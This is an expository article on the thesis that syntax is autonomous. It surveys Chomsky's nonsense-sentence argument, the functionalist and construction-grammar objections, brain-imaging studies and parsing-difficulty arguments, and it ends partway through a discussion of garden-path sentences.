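# The autonomy of syntax and the challenge from probabilistic and neural language models

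## What it means to call syntax autonomous

The autonomy of syntax is the thesis that whether a sentence is grammatically well formed cannot be defined by what it means, how likely people are to say it or how easily they understand it. Noam Chomsky set out the thesis in 1957, and it became a founding idea of generative grammar, the research tradition that describes a language with explicit rules that specify its sentences and their structures. Linguists have disputed the thesis ever since. Computer systems that learn to predict text have renewed the dispute because they produce fluent, well-formed sentences without being given rules of grammar.

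Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, made the case with two strings of words:

> Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
>
> Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, and in 1957 it was safe to assume that nobody had ever said either. Yet any speaker of English recognises the first as a sentence of the language and the second as a jumble. Chomsky inferred that "grammatical" can mean neither "meaningful" nor "statistically close to English", and concluded that "grammar is autonomous and independent of meaning". He wanted a device that would generate all the grammatical strings of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. To build it, he proposed to start from clear cases of both and let the simplest grammar that gets those right decide the doubtful ones. He also allowed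 for degrees of grammaticality, so the first sentence might be less grammatical than "the book seems interesting" as long as it still ranked above its reversal.

### Basic terms

A sentence is grammatical if it is well formed according to the rules a speaker has internalised. "The child seems sleeping" is ungrammatical in English, although listeners can understand it. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it, largely from what speakers accept. A sentence is acceptable if speakers judge that it sounds good, which depends only partly on whether it is grammatical. A hurried reader, for example, may accept "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although the rule of agreement requires "is". In 1957 Chomsky still treated the two notions as the same, glossing "actually grammatical" as "acceptable to a native speaker", but he separated them in *Aspects of the Theory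 of Syntax* (1965).

That later book also made standard the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory, attention and time. Someone who writes "the key to the cabinets are" and then corrects it has the competence but made an error of performance.

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. After "I saw a fragile", a good one gives "vase" a far higher probability than "of". The string probability is the probability the model gives to a whole string, and it comes from multiplying the probabilities of the successive words:

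$$P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

If "dogs" has probability 0.01 at the start of a string and "bark" has probability 0.25 after "dogs", the string "dogs bark" has probability 0.0025. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. In base 2, "bark" has a surprisal of 2 bits here, and a word half as likely would have 3. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the words in a string add up to the negative logarithm of the string's probability.

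A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. In *The Autonomy of Syntax*, Adger (2017) makes one by adding a single letter to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which gives "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously". Chomsky's own pair is not minimal, because its second sentence reverses the word order of the first and so moves every word except "ideas".

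### Three claims under one name

"Autonomy" refers to at least three different claims, so people who argue about it are often arguing about different things. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

Irreducibility is the claim that nobody can define grammaticality by meaning, likelihood or ease of processing. To refute it, someone would have to produce a definition that uses no syntactic notions and still sorts strings into grammatical and ungrammatical as the speakers' own rules do. A correlation would not be enough, because most of what people say is grammatical, sensible and fairly easy to follow, so these properties will correlate to some extent anyway. The test is whether the definition sorts strings correctly when they have some of these properties but not others. A definition would also fail if it brought syntax back in under another name. Chomsky ruled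 out one such move in advance, which was to call "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" grammatical because somebody might say it in some far-fetched setting. The definition would still have to explain why a speaker might say that sentence and never its reversal.

David Adger, a syntactician at Queen Mary University of London, thinks that outsiders often take this claim to be stronger than it is. In *Syntax*, a blog post about his paper, Adger (2017) summarized the thesis as "Just that syntax exists". Although he holds that syntax is irreducible, he accepts that frequency and processing affect how people use syntactic structures, and that probabilistic models can teach linguists a good deal about how children acquire language and how adults process it. He also connects syntax to meaning more than Chomsky did in 1957. Adger argues that grammatical categories have interpretations, whereas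 Chomsky held that the "to" of "I want to go" and the "do" of "did he come?" have no independent meaning.

Adger's treatment of word order shows how close the connection can get. English speakers say "those three green balls" and not "those green three balls", and across languages the adjective tends to belong closest to the noun, with the numeral further out and the demonstrative furthest. Adger suggests that the reason for this lies outside syntax. To pick out three green balls from a bowl of red and green ones, you can select the green balls and then take three of them, or you can form every possible group of three and then discard each group that contains a red ball. With five balls of each colour, the first procedure leaves 10 groups to choose among, while the second means keeping track of 120. On this proposal, syntax fixes the easier procedure as a hierarchy of categories. A reader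 of the blog post objected that "those green triples of balls" seems to require the harder procedure and yet causes no difficulty. Adger answered that he finds the phrase a little odd, as though the triple were green, and that it may involve two separate computations. The proposal is only a sketch, but it explains a fact of word order by the effort that a non-linguistic task takes. This is consistent with Adger's defence of autonomy because he does not claim that every property of syntax has a syntactic cause.

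Chomsky's claim is closer to self-containedness: syntactic computations use only syntactic categories, and outside factors do not alter them. Adger finds this version in the middle chapters of *Syntactic Structures* and in remarks Chomsky made in 1982. Syntax exchanges information with the systems for meaning and sound, but those systems do not change which computations it allows. A syntactic rule that had to mention meaning, discourse or frequency would refute the claim. Candidates are easy to find. In Palauan, a language of the western Pacific, a preposition-like element appears, roughly, with objects that are human or specific, and being human seems to be a fact about the world. A defender can reply that the rule uses a syntactic feature that happens to match the meaning. This reply is fair if the feature does other work in the syntax. Otherwise the defender has only relabelled the counterexample,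 and if any counterexample can be relabelled, the claim is no longer testable.

Adger separates two questions: whether structure building is autonomous, and how far the categories it uses are peculiar to syntax. He defends the autonomy of structure building, in which the system manipulates categories by their form and not their meaning. The categories themselves, he argues, are borrowed from general thought, but very selectively. Languages can mark on the verb how many participants an event has, but never their colour. Many languages have a verb form that expresses surprise, but none has one for worry. The linguist Kenneth Hale described how the Warlpiri of central Australia think of making a thing as reshaping something eternal. He found that outlook in their ritual, their kinship system and their verbs for making, but not in their grammar. Adger counts this restriction on which concepts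 grammars take up as another kind of autonomy. It is a much looser kind, since a functionalist could try to explain the restriction by what speakers most need to communicate.

Explanatory independence is the claim that generalisations about syntactic structure explain facts that no other kind of account explains. In Chomsky's example "the shooting of the hunters", the hunters may be either the shooters or the victims. "The growling of lions" and "the raising of flowers" have the same sequence of categories but only one reading each. Chomsky's 1957 grammar explained this difference without referring to meaning. It derived such phrases by transformations, rules that turn one structure into another. One transformation takes "lions growl" to "the growling of lions", and another takes "John raises flowers" to "the raising of flowers". English has both "the hunters shoot" and "they shoot the hunters",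 so the phrase about the hunters has two sources and therefore two readings. English has neither "they growl lions" nor "flowers raise", so the other two phrases each have one source and one reading.

A sceptic can answer that growling is not something one does to a lion. To refute explanatory independence, the sceptic would need answers of that kind to work wherever the structural account does. Adger describes one serious attempt. In "No woman denies that she wrote a novel", the pronoun "she" can stand for each woman in turn, but in "A man who no woman likes denies that she wrote a novel", it cannot. The structural explanation is that "no woman" can control only pronouns within its scope, which ends at the edge of the relative clause containing it. Karen van Hoek proposed in 1996 to replace scope with prominence, so that the phrase controlling the pronoun is the one that names the more salient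 participant, the movable Figure rather than the stationary Ground. The two explanations make different predictions for the verb "contain", because its subject is the Ground. If control depended on prominence, "its" should not be able to vary with the book in "Each book contains its author's biography as an initial chapter", but it can. This case therefore favours the structural account. Other rivals might still succeed, so explanatory independence has to be defended phenomenon by phenomenon.

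Formal logic shows that the claims are separable. The rules of a proof system for first-order logic refer only to the shapes of formulas, so the system is self-contained. But it is not irreducible to meaning, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that the provable formulas are exactly those true under every interpretation, and one could therefore define "provable" by meaning. The system still has explanatory independence, since explaining why one theorem has a short proof and another has only very long ones requires looking at the rules. If Palauan's object-marking rule really does refer to humanness, Palauan syntax is not self-contained, but it is still irreducible, because English speakers describe the same human beings without adding a marker, so meaning does not determine which strings are grammatical. French gender is also irreducible, since nothing about tables makes "la table"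 right and "le table" wrong, but a list of such facts explains little beyond itself.

### How Croft and Newmeyer divide the thesis

In *Autonomy and Functionalist Linguistics* (1995), William Croft distinguished two kinds of autonomy, arbitrariness and self-containedness. Syntax is arbitrary if some of its elements or rules do not follow from meaning, discourse or anything else outside it, as with the gender of French nouns. It is self-contained if those elements and rules also form a closed system, interacting only with one another. Most functionalists, the linguists who explain grammar by what speakers use it for, accept that syntax is arbitrary. According to Croft, they disagree with generative linguists about whether it is also self-contained.

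Arbitrariness supports only part of the claim that syntax is irreducible. If any rules of a language are arbitrary in Croft's sense, then meaning and communicative function cannot by themselves determine which sentences are grammatical. But statistics over words could still capture an arbitrary convention, since French speakers say "la table" all the time and "le table" hardly ever. Someone can therefore accept Croft's point in full and still hope to replace grammaticality with probability.

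Frederick Newmeyer, a generative linguist at the University of Washington, separated three theses in *The Form-Function Problem in Linguistics* (1998) and recorded who accepts each. He distinguished "external" functionalists, who regard a grammar as a stable system linking forms to meanings and uses, from "integrative" functionalists, who deny that one can usefully separate the system from its use.

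| Newmeyer's thesis | What it asserts | Generative linguists | External functionalists | Integrative functionalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of syntax | The mind has a system whose basic terms are syntactic, with no source in meaning or discourse, and whose principles of combination refer to nothing outside it | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Autonomy of knowledge of language | Linguists can and should characterise competence independently of performance and of the social, cognitive and communicative factors in use | Accept | Mostly accept | Reject |
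| Autonomy of grammar | The mind has a system whose basic terms are structural elements particular to language, and whose principles of combination refer to nothing outside it | Accept | Mostly accept | Reject |

Newmeyer's definition of the autonomy of syntax is nearly identical in wording to that of self-containedness. The autonomy of grammar is a weaker claim, because it allows the basic elements of grammar to carry meaning. Ronald Langacker's Cognitive Grammar, which treats a language as an inventory of conventional pairings of form and meaning, is compatible with an autonomous grammar but not with an autonomous syntax. The distinction between grammatical and acceptable sentences depends on the autonomy of knowledge. Without that autonomy, there would be no fact about the English agreement rule beyond what people say and tolerate, and "The key to the cabinets are on the table" would be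 a rarer pattern rather than a mistake.

### Four claims that autonomy does not include

The most common confusion is between autonomy and innateness, partly because Chomsky believes in both. A syntax could be autonomous even if it were learned, just as children learn the rules of chess, which refer only to pieces and squares. Innate capacities also need not be syntactic. Adger points out that Langacker's theory relies on inborn capacities such as the perception of Figure and Ground, but has no separate level of syntax. When Shalom Lappin and Stuart Shieber defended statistical models in 2007 against "simple arguments for rich innate structure", Adger objected that the argument from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" had never been an argument for innate structure. Newmeyer accepts all three theses in the table, but finds serious problems in the classic argument that children hear too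 little to learn grammar from experience. He believes in an innate component because of separate evidence that some grammatical impairments run in families.

Autonomy is also compatible with listeners working out syntax and meaning together, because a rule that refers only to nouns and verbs still does so however early listeners consult their meanings. Some of Chomsky's wording could suggest instead that listeners work out the syntax of a sentence first and its meaning afterwards. He wrote that linguists can study the relation between syntax and semantics only once they have settled the syntactic structure on independent grounds, and that understanding a sentence first requires reconstructing its analysis on each level. The first remark is about the order of research, while the second is about what comprehension depends on, and listeners could meet that requirement while building structure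 and meaning together, word by word. Newmeyer (2001), in *Where is Functional Explanation?*, cites experimental evidence that they do interpret sentences as they recognise the constituents, and sees no threat to autonomy in it.

The thesis also doesn't imply that syntax has its own region of the brain. In *autonomous syntax*, a post to a mailing list for functional linguists, Newmeyer (1997) answered people who thought that the failure to find such a region had refuted the thesis. He argued that even if humans have innate neural structures dedicated to grammar, those structures might be spread all over the brain. He borrowed the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that hips and hearts need a cohesive shape because they move things around in physical space, whereas an organ of computation needs only the right connections. He also quoted Chomsky saying that the term "language organ" was an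 analogy about growth under genetic control.

The last confusion is about whether an autonomous syntax can have been shaped historically by its use. Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney objected in 1989 that autonomy makes language "unconstrained and unshaped by purpose or function". In *Generative Grammar and Functional Explanation*, Newmeyer contrasts this with Chomsky's statement that significant connections between structure and function have "never been in doubt". Newmeyer thinks the evidence for such shaping is overwhelming, and his leading example is a correlation in word order. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, tend to have prepositions, while languages that put the verb last tend to have postpositions, which follow their noun. Mixed languages exist but are rare. John Hawkins explained this pattern by the speed of parsing. In "put the book on the table",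 only "the book" separates "put" from "on", and a listener who has heard "on" knows all the main parts of the verb phrase. In a mixed language with the order "put the book the table on", the listener would have to hear "the table" as well before reaching "on".

Functional pressure can shape a grammar over generations without being part of it. Newmeyer contrasts the "atomistic" view, that each property of a particular grammar has its own functional motivation, with the "holistic" view, which he defends. On the holistic view, function influences grammars through use, acquisition and change, and linguists can detect that influence only by comparing many languages. For example, the rule that puts English prepositions before their nouns does not refer to the listener's convenience, though that convenience may explain why so many grammars have such a rule.

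### The functionalist opposition

These clarifications leave a real disagreement. Nuyts, in *Autonomous vs. non-autonomous syntax*, asks whether linguists can both describe and motivate the structure of sentences in isolation, or must bring in meaning, the setting in which people communicate and general principles of mental organisation. Functionalists say they must. Johanna Nichols wrote in 1984 that the whole situation in which people communicate "motivates, constrains, explains, or otherwise determines" the structure of grammar, and that a purely structural account is inadequate even as an account of structure.

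Critics of autonomy draw one argument from language change. Bybee (1998), in *A Functionalist Approach to Grammar*, observes that speakers constantly replace old constructions with new ones, and argues that all existing grammar probably arose through the processes seen in documented changes. If meaning and use created every rule, a description that leaves them out seems to omit what matters most. Anderson, in *The Non-autonomy of Syntax*, argues from a comparison with phonology. Phonologists take their categories to correlate with phonetic substance, and he finds it anomalous that modern grammars usually don't ground syntactic categories in meaning in the same way. Functionalists also have an explanation for grammatical patterns with no obvious purpose. Speakers want economy, hearers want clarity, and different languages settle such conflicts differently, so one should expect some of these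 patterns if function shapes form. Newmeyer uses this last point to defend autonomy. If a language's structure results from many competing pressures, he argues, nobody can write its grammar as a list of structures each paired with the pressure behind it, so the structures need a description of their own.

The exchange on the mailing list showed how hard it is to settle the matter by example. In his 1997 post, Newmeyer insisted that autonomy concerns the relation between "form and form". It would survive even if every noun, verb and construction could be defined exactly by meaning, provided that some important generalisations still held only over form. His example was Matthew Dryer's finding that word-order correlations follow the direction in which a language's phrases branch, not semantic relations such as that between a head and its dependents. A reply in the same thread, *autonomous syntax*,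 offered two explanations that do not require autonomous syntax. The first is that some constructions descend historically from others, so relative clauses and prepositional phrases inherit the order of the possessive phrases they came from. The second is that speakers may prefer to place a relational word between the things it relates. Hawkins's parsing explanation is a fourth account of much the same facts. Some of these accounts are compatible, since a structural pattern can have a historical cause. But a defender of explanatory independence needs a case where the structural statement explains something that history and parsing cannot, and word-order correlations are probably not the best place to look for one.

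Functionalists accept that speakers can tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order. Langacker's explanation is that the first sentence fits patterns speakers have abstracted from expressions they have met, although its parts clash in meaning, while the reversal fits no such pattern. Whether those patterns are themselves syntax is disputed. Other critics would replace the patterns with a single measurable quantity: how well the situation a sentence describes fits what people know of the world, how easily a listener can assign the sentence a structure, how probable the string of words is, or that probability corrected for the sentence's length and the rarity of its words. Which of these properties, if any, could replace grammaticality?

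## Grammaticality and plausible meaning

A sentence can be grammatical without having a plausible meaning. "The man bit the dog" describes a less plausible event than "The dog bit the man", but the two sentences are equally grammatical. People need sentences like the first to report, imagine or deny implausible events. It is harder to dismiss the less strict proposal that a string of words is grammatical if and only if its meaning is coherent, rather than plausible. On that proposal, speakers reject some strings simply because they make no sense.

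"If and only if" means that every grammatical string must make sense and every string that makes sense must be grammatical. Chomsky argued against both requirements in 1957. According to Adger, he was answering the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had written four years earlier that linguists must solve the "problem of defining the general notion of significant sequence". Adger grants that linguistics needs a theory of meaning. Chomsky objected that linguists could not take a notion of significance for granted, so they should first work out which strings are grammatical and then build a theory of meaning on the result.

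### Nonsense sentences and sensible mistakes

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but does not make sense. Nothing colourless is green, and ideas neither have colours nor sleep. People still treat the string as a sentence, even when they aren't asked to judge it. Adger notes that they read it aloud with a different intonation from the same words in reverse order, and that they don't recall the two equally well. He also cites a 1963 experiment in which George Miller and Stephen Isard found that listeners could pick out such strings from background noise more easily than ungrammatical ones.

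A defender of the proposal can reply that the sentence does have a meaning, though an absurd one. Anyone who agrees that ideas do not sleep must have some grasp of what it would mean for them to sleep, whereas "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" gives a reader nothing to agree or disagree with. That is a fair answer to Chomsky's pair, but it doesn't help with Adger's minimal pair, because a reader can work out the same absurd meaning just as easily from "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" as from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

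Minimal pairs like this rule out a whole family of proposals. Suppose that meaning alone settles whether a string *s* is grammatical, by some rule *f*, however subtle:

$$\text{grammatical}(s) = f(\text{meaning}(s))$$

Any two strings with the same meaning must then have the same status, so a single pair of synonymous strings, one grammatical and the other not, refutes every possible *f*. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the two strings mean the same, for instance by arguing that the ending of "sleeps" means that one thing is sleeping, which conflicts with the plural "ideas". But English agreement doesn't depend on how many objects there are. "The scissors are sharp" can be about one tool, and "the furniture is old" is usually about several objects. Meaning does have some influence on agreement, since British speakers say "the committee are divided" when they have the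 members in mind, but it wouldn't tell a learner that "scissors" takes a plural verb.

A string can also make sense without being grammatical. Listeners easily interpret "The child seems sleeping" by analogy with "The book seems interesting", but they still reject it. They accept "The child seems asleep", even though "asleep" means nearly the same thing as "sleeping". The pattern reverses before a noun, where English allows "the sleeping child" but not "the asleep child". A difference in meaning could explain this only if it made "sleeping" unsuitable after "seems" but suitable before a noun, and did the opposite for "asleep".

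Adger reports that Newmeyer collected many cases of this kind. "Anson likes Lilly" and "Anson is fond of Lilly" are close paraphrases, yet "Lilly is liked by Anson" is grammatical and "Lilly is fonded by Anson" is not. The two expressions may not be exact synonyms, since one can like a person on first meeting but fondness tends to take time. That difference doesn't explain the contrast, because "Lilly is cherished by Anson" is also grammatical, and cherishing takes at least as long. Unlike "fond", "like" and "cherish" are verbs. A defender of the meaning-based account therefore has to show that being a verb is a matter of meaning.

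### Learned pairings of form and meaning

The strongest opposition comes from linguists who accept these examples and explain them without an autonomous syntax. According to Adger, Langacker, in his Cognitive Grammar, and Adele Goldberg, in her closely related construction grammar, both concede that neither meaning nor statistical pattern alone is enough to define grammaticality, but hold that the two together are.

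The basic unit in Langacker's theory is the symbolic unit, which joins how an expression sounds (its "phonological pole") to what it means (its "semantic pole"). Words are symbolic units, and so are the larger patterns that speakers abstract from experience, which Langacker calls constructional schemas. Goldberg's best-known example is the two-object pattern in "She gave him a book", which she pairs with the idea of transfer. That pairing explains why "She baked him a cake" implies that she meant him to have the cake, although "bake" does not itself express giving.

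On this view, a string can be faulty because the meanings of its parts clash or because it fits no schema, and the two faults are independent. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has only the first fault, while "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" has both. "The child seems sleeping" and "Lilly is fonded by Anson" would have only the second, since the meanings of their parts combine easily. The account therefore sorts all of the examples correctly.

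It also uses the distinction between Figure and Ground, which simple word statistics lack. If the subject of a sentence is its Figure and the verb agrees with the Figure, then the verb in "The key to the cabinets is on the table" agrees with "key", even though "cabinets" is nearer. Agreement is then a convention that directly links a way of perceiving scenes to the form of a verb.

Much of the evidence about vocabulary supports this approach. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, point out that many grammatical patterns apply only to particular words or small classes of words, such as the verbs that allow two objects. People also store whole phrases like "give me a break" and half-open patterns like "the X-er the Y-er", and children's vocabularies grow in step with their grammar. A single inventory that runs from words to abstract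 patterns accounts for all these facts without separating the dictionary from the grammar. But meaning alone does not easily explain which words fit which patterns. "She gave the museum a painting" is fine, but many speakers reject "She donated the museum a painting", although donating is a way of giving.

Adger replies that some facts about meaning depend on syntactic structure. He argued against van Hoek's use of Figure and Ground with the verb "contain", whose subject is the Ground and yet can control a pronoun. Brian MacWhinney proposed a different non-syntactic source of control, the perspective from which a listener takes in the sentence, which usually belongs to the phrase that comes first. Adger tests this on Palauan, which puts the verb first, then the object, then the subject. In a sentence with the order "respect everyone their neighbours", the phrase for "everyone" precedes the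 subject and refers to humans, so on MacWhinney's account it should hold the perspective and control "their". But the sentence does not mean that each person is respected by his or her own neighbours. It can have that meaning only if the speaker moves "everyone" in front of the verb. A structural account predicts this change, because an object inside the verb phrase is too low in the structure to have the subject in its scope, and moving it to the front raises it. MacWhinney's account does not predict it, because it treats fronted topics as setting the scene and not as holding the perspective.

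However, Carol Georgopoulos, whose Palauan examples Adger uses, concluded that both structure and linear order matter. A Palauan subject cannot control a pronoun inside the object either, unless the speaker moves the subject to the right.

Adger's other main example comes from Chinese, where the particle *dou* marks how far the scope of a phrase like "every man" extends. Consider a sentence meaning roughly "At the top of the letter every man got is the name of his wife". "His" can vary from man to man, so that each man's letters carry his own wife's name, when *dou* is in the main clause but not when it is inside the relative clause. Adger takes this as support for the principle that a phrase controls a pronoun only within the phrase's scope. He finds it hard to believe that speakers of many unrelated languages, with different word orders, would each abstract the same principle from what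 they hear, especially since word order often doesn't indicate scope.

This argument is weaker than the one from "contain". Chinese learners can hear *dou*, so they could pair its position with a meaning, as a schema does. They may not need to learn the general principle either, because a pronoun outside the scope of "every man" has no range of men to vary over. But meaning doesn't explain where scope ends. The scope of "no woman" stops at the edge of an English relative clause, while the scope of "every man" can extend beyond a Chinese relative clause if *dou* is outside it. A schema could record that difference, but it would have to mention clauses.

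### Whether schemas replace syntax or restate it

The answer depends on what fills the slots in a schema. To allow "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a schema has to allow contradictory adjectives, a noun that neither adjective suits and a verb that does not suit the noun. Its slots must therefore require something like adjective, noun and plural verb, rather than meanings that fit together. If those are syntactic categories, the schema is a syntactic rule with a meaning attached.

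Langacker answers that the categories are themselves very abstract meanings. A noun designates a thing, a verb a process followed through time, and an adjective a relation considered apart from time. He counts even liking as a process, though nothing has to change while Anson likes Lilly. "Fonded" would then be impossible because "fond" doesn't designate a process. This would reduce the categories to meaning if someone could tell, without looking at the grammar, that English presents liking as extended in time and fondness as timeless, but it is hard to see how anyone could. If the evidence that "fond" designates a timeless relation is that it behaves like an adjective, the definition depends on the syntactic category it was meant to explain.

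Schemas therefore do not refute irreducibility. Langacker and Goldberg in effect accept that speakers must learn which forms are conventional and can't work them out from what they want to say. They instead reject self-containedness, because they deny that grammar has any units without meaning. The two camps are closer on this point than they were in 1957. Adger observes that generative linguists now usually propose a meaning for each grammatical element they posit, including the "to" of "I want to go", which Tim Stowell argued in 1982 has its own meaning. Even a close match between structures and meanings would not reduce one to the other, since "likes" and "is fond of" would still combine with different endings.

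### Evidence from the brain

Some neuroscientists have looked for autonomous syntax in the brain. If certain regions responded to sentence structure regardless of what the words meant, that would at least suggest that the brain computes syntax separately from meaning. Most of these studies use functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen.

Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene (2011), in *Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences*, reasoned that neural activity should grow with each word added to a phrase being built. They showed people twelve-word French sequences built from phrases of one, two, three, four, six or twelve words. Twenty people read real words, and another 20 read versions in which nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words but the grammatical words and endings stayed. An English equivalent is "I tosieve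 that you should begept the tropufal of your tew viroate".

With real words, activity rose with phrase length in six regions of the left hemisphere. When the content words were nonsense, this effect met the same strict statistical threshold in only one region, in the inferior frontal cortex. It met a looser threshold in a neighbouring frontal region and in a region of the posterior temporal cortex. Pallier and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in these three regions, and concluded that the regions can extract "abstract syntactic frames" independently of other language areas. In the other three regions, phrase length had a significantly weaker effect with nonsense words than with real ones.

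The weak point in Pallier and colleagues' study is the claim that three regions behaved alike with and without meaning, because a comparison between two groups of 20 can easily miss a difference. Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024) raised this and other objections in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*. Pallier and colleagues had used the same data to choose their regions and to measure the effects, and had averaged across brains although the location of language areas varies slightly from person to person. Shain and colleagues ran three experiments in English with 74 people. They located each person's language regions separately, and in the main experiment the same 40 people read both real and nonsense words.

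In five of the six regions, activity rose with phrase length even when the words were nonsense. But every region was also sensitive to real words, so none responded to structure alone. The posterior temporal region came closest. It responded more to real words overall, but phrase length had almost exactly the same effect on it whether the words were real or nonsense. Shain and colleagues also found that fragments such as "over the floodlit" produced as strong an effect of length as complete phrases did, whereas Pallier and colleagues had found weaker activity for fragments that crossed phrase boundaries.

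The result for nonsense words supports irreducibility, because the response depends on how words fit together even when they have hardly any plausible meaning to express. The result for fragments limits this conclusion, because sensitivity to well-ordered stretches of words is not yet evidence that the brain builds the nested phrases of a generative grammar. Shain and colleagues add that nonsense still carries some meaning, since a reader of "There are blickets inside the dax!" learns that a dax can contain things. Nonsense words may also be harder to parse, since many theories hold that syntactic information is stored with each word. This could explain why phrase length had a larger effect in the frontal regions when the words were real.

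Fedorenko and colleagues had already compared syntax with word meaning in three experiments with 49 people. In one, 22 people read sentences in which a verb had the wrong meaning for its context, had the wrong grammatical form or appeared in a different font. Five of the six language regions responded more to the wrong meaning than to the wrong form, and none responded reliably more to the wrong form than to the change of font. In another, 14 people read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure, such as an active sentence and its passive. The regions' response, which weakens with repetition, recovered about equally in both cases. In the third, 15 people judged whether paired sentences meant the same, and two regions responded more when the sentences differed in a word than when they differed in structure. No region in any experiment responded more to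 syntax than to word meaning.

Fedorenko and colleagues infer that the language network is involved more in processing meaning than form, and that their findings do not fit a view of syntax as a computation that works the same way whatever it combines. This challenges self-containedness only indirectly, because two computations can share a region without altering each other, and functional MRI cannot separate neighbouring groups of cells. Fedorenko and colleagues also acknowledge that readers often miss small grammatical errors. The findings do not challenge irreducibility, because a shared location does not show how to define "sleep" as right and "sleeps" as wrong by meaning.

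Two studies used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing, and tried to change syntax while keeping meaning nearly constant. *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax* (Matar, Dirani and colleagues, 2021) used Arabic, where adding a definite article to "chair" turns "a purple chair" into "The chair is purple", and adding another to "purple" makes it "the purple chair". The left posterior temporal cortex was sensitive to the difference. *Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) placed lists such as "lamps, dolls, guitars" either inside a sentence or inside a longer list. The same words produced more activity in the sentence, from about 250 milliseconds. These designs are better suited to the question than comparisons of real words with nonsense, although putting a list in a sentence still adds some meaning.

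Newer work has not cleanly separated syntax from meaning in the brain. Chang, Jefferies and Jackson (2026), in *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, pooled earlier imaging studies and found that demanding syntax engages regions across the network that people use to select the meaning a context requires. Fedorenko and colleagues distrust this method because pooling reported locations blurs differences between individual brains. The overlap could also arise because difficult syntax and difficult meanings both require effort to choose between alternatives. By contrast, *Neural Networks for Semantic and Syntactic Prediction and Visual-Motor Statistical Learning*, a 2025 study of readers with and without dyslexia, reports separate networks for predicting meaning and syntax. However, both kinds of prediction activated part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, and a direct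 comparison of regions found differences only in visual areas at the back of the brain.

A dispute about scrambled sentences is closer to the original question because it concerns whether people can combine meanings without syntax. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* reports that the language network responds normally to sentences with locally scrambled word order, as long as related words stay close together. It favours the view that people can combine meanings at least partly independently of syntactic structure. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* proposes instead that readers mentally restore the order as they go. People could reconstruct such sentences in a task that revealed the words one at a time, and the network was no longer fully engaged when the researchers made parsing impossible. If that explanation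 is right, even the response to scrambled sentences depends on finding a structure for them. Comprehension would then rely on syntax much as Chomsky supposed, though meaning might still help readers to find the structure.

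## Grammaticality and ease of parsing

Speakers might reject a string simply because it is too hard to process. On this proposal, a string is ungrammatical just when people cannot parse it, meaning that they cannot assign it a structure and an interpretation in real time, or can do so only at high cost. The attraction is economy. Everyone agrees that people have limited memory and attention, and if those limits explained which strings sound wrong, linguists would not need to suppose that speakers also know a grammar. If *k* is the highest cost that a grammatical string may have, the proposal is:

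$$\text{grammatical}(s) \iff \text{cost}(s) \le k$$

A single grammatical string that people find harder to parse than some ungrammatical one is enough to refute this for every value of *k*, because any *k* high enough to admit the grammatical string would also admit the ungrammatical one.

### Grammatical sentences that defeat readers

In 1963 Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller discussed the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Most people cannot understand it at first, but it follows from an ordinary rule of English. Speakers can put a clause after a noun to identify the thing they mean, so they can expand "The rat ate the malt" into "The rat the cat killed ate the malt". Adding "the dog chased" after "the cat" by the same rule gives the full example. Linguists call this centre-embedding, because each new clause sits inside another, between that clause's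 subject and verb.

| Words read | What the reader can conclude | Subjects still without a verb |
|---|---|---|
| The rat | The sentence is about a rat | rat |
| the cat | A clause about the rat has begun | rat, cat |
| the dog | A clause about the cat has begun | rat, cat, dog |
| chased | The dog chased the cat | rat, cat |
| killed | The cat killed the rat | rat |
| ate the malt | The rat ate the malt | none |

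In "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", the reader has to hold three subjects in mind before reaching any verb, and the verbs then come in the reverse order of their subjects. The same events are easy to follow in "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt", where each subject gets its verb before the next clause starts.

Some researchers, including Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, see no reason to credit speakers with knowledge of sentences they cannot use. A rule against double embedding in English would wrongly exclude "The book everyone I know recommends is out of print". That sentence also has a clause inside a clause in the middle, but it causes little trouble, probably because "the book", "everyone" and "I" are harder to mix up than the three animals in the rat sentence. Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, compared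 knowledge of a language with knowledge of arithmetic, which is more than a person's collected answers to sums. Someone who can't multiply two five-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper without learning any new arithmetic, and a reader can likewise work out the rat sentence with a pencil.

Grammatical sentences can also be hard to parse for reasons other than memory. "The horse raced past the barn fell" contains just one embedded clause, but readers take "raced" as the main verb and then cannot fit "fell" into the sentence. It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Psychologists call it a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to the wrong structure. "The horse ridden past the barn fell" has the same structure but is much easier, since "ridden" cannot be a main verb. The first sentence is therefore hard because "raced" happens to be both a past tense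 and a participle.

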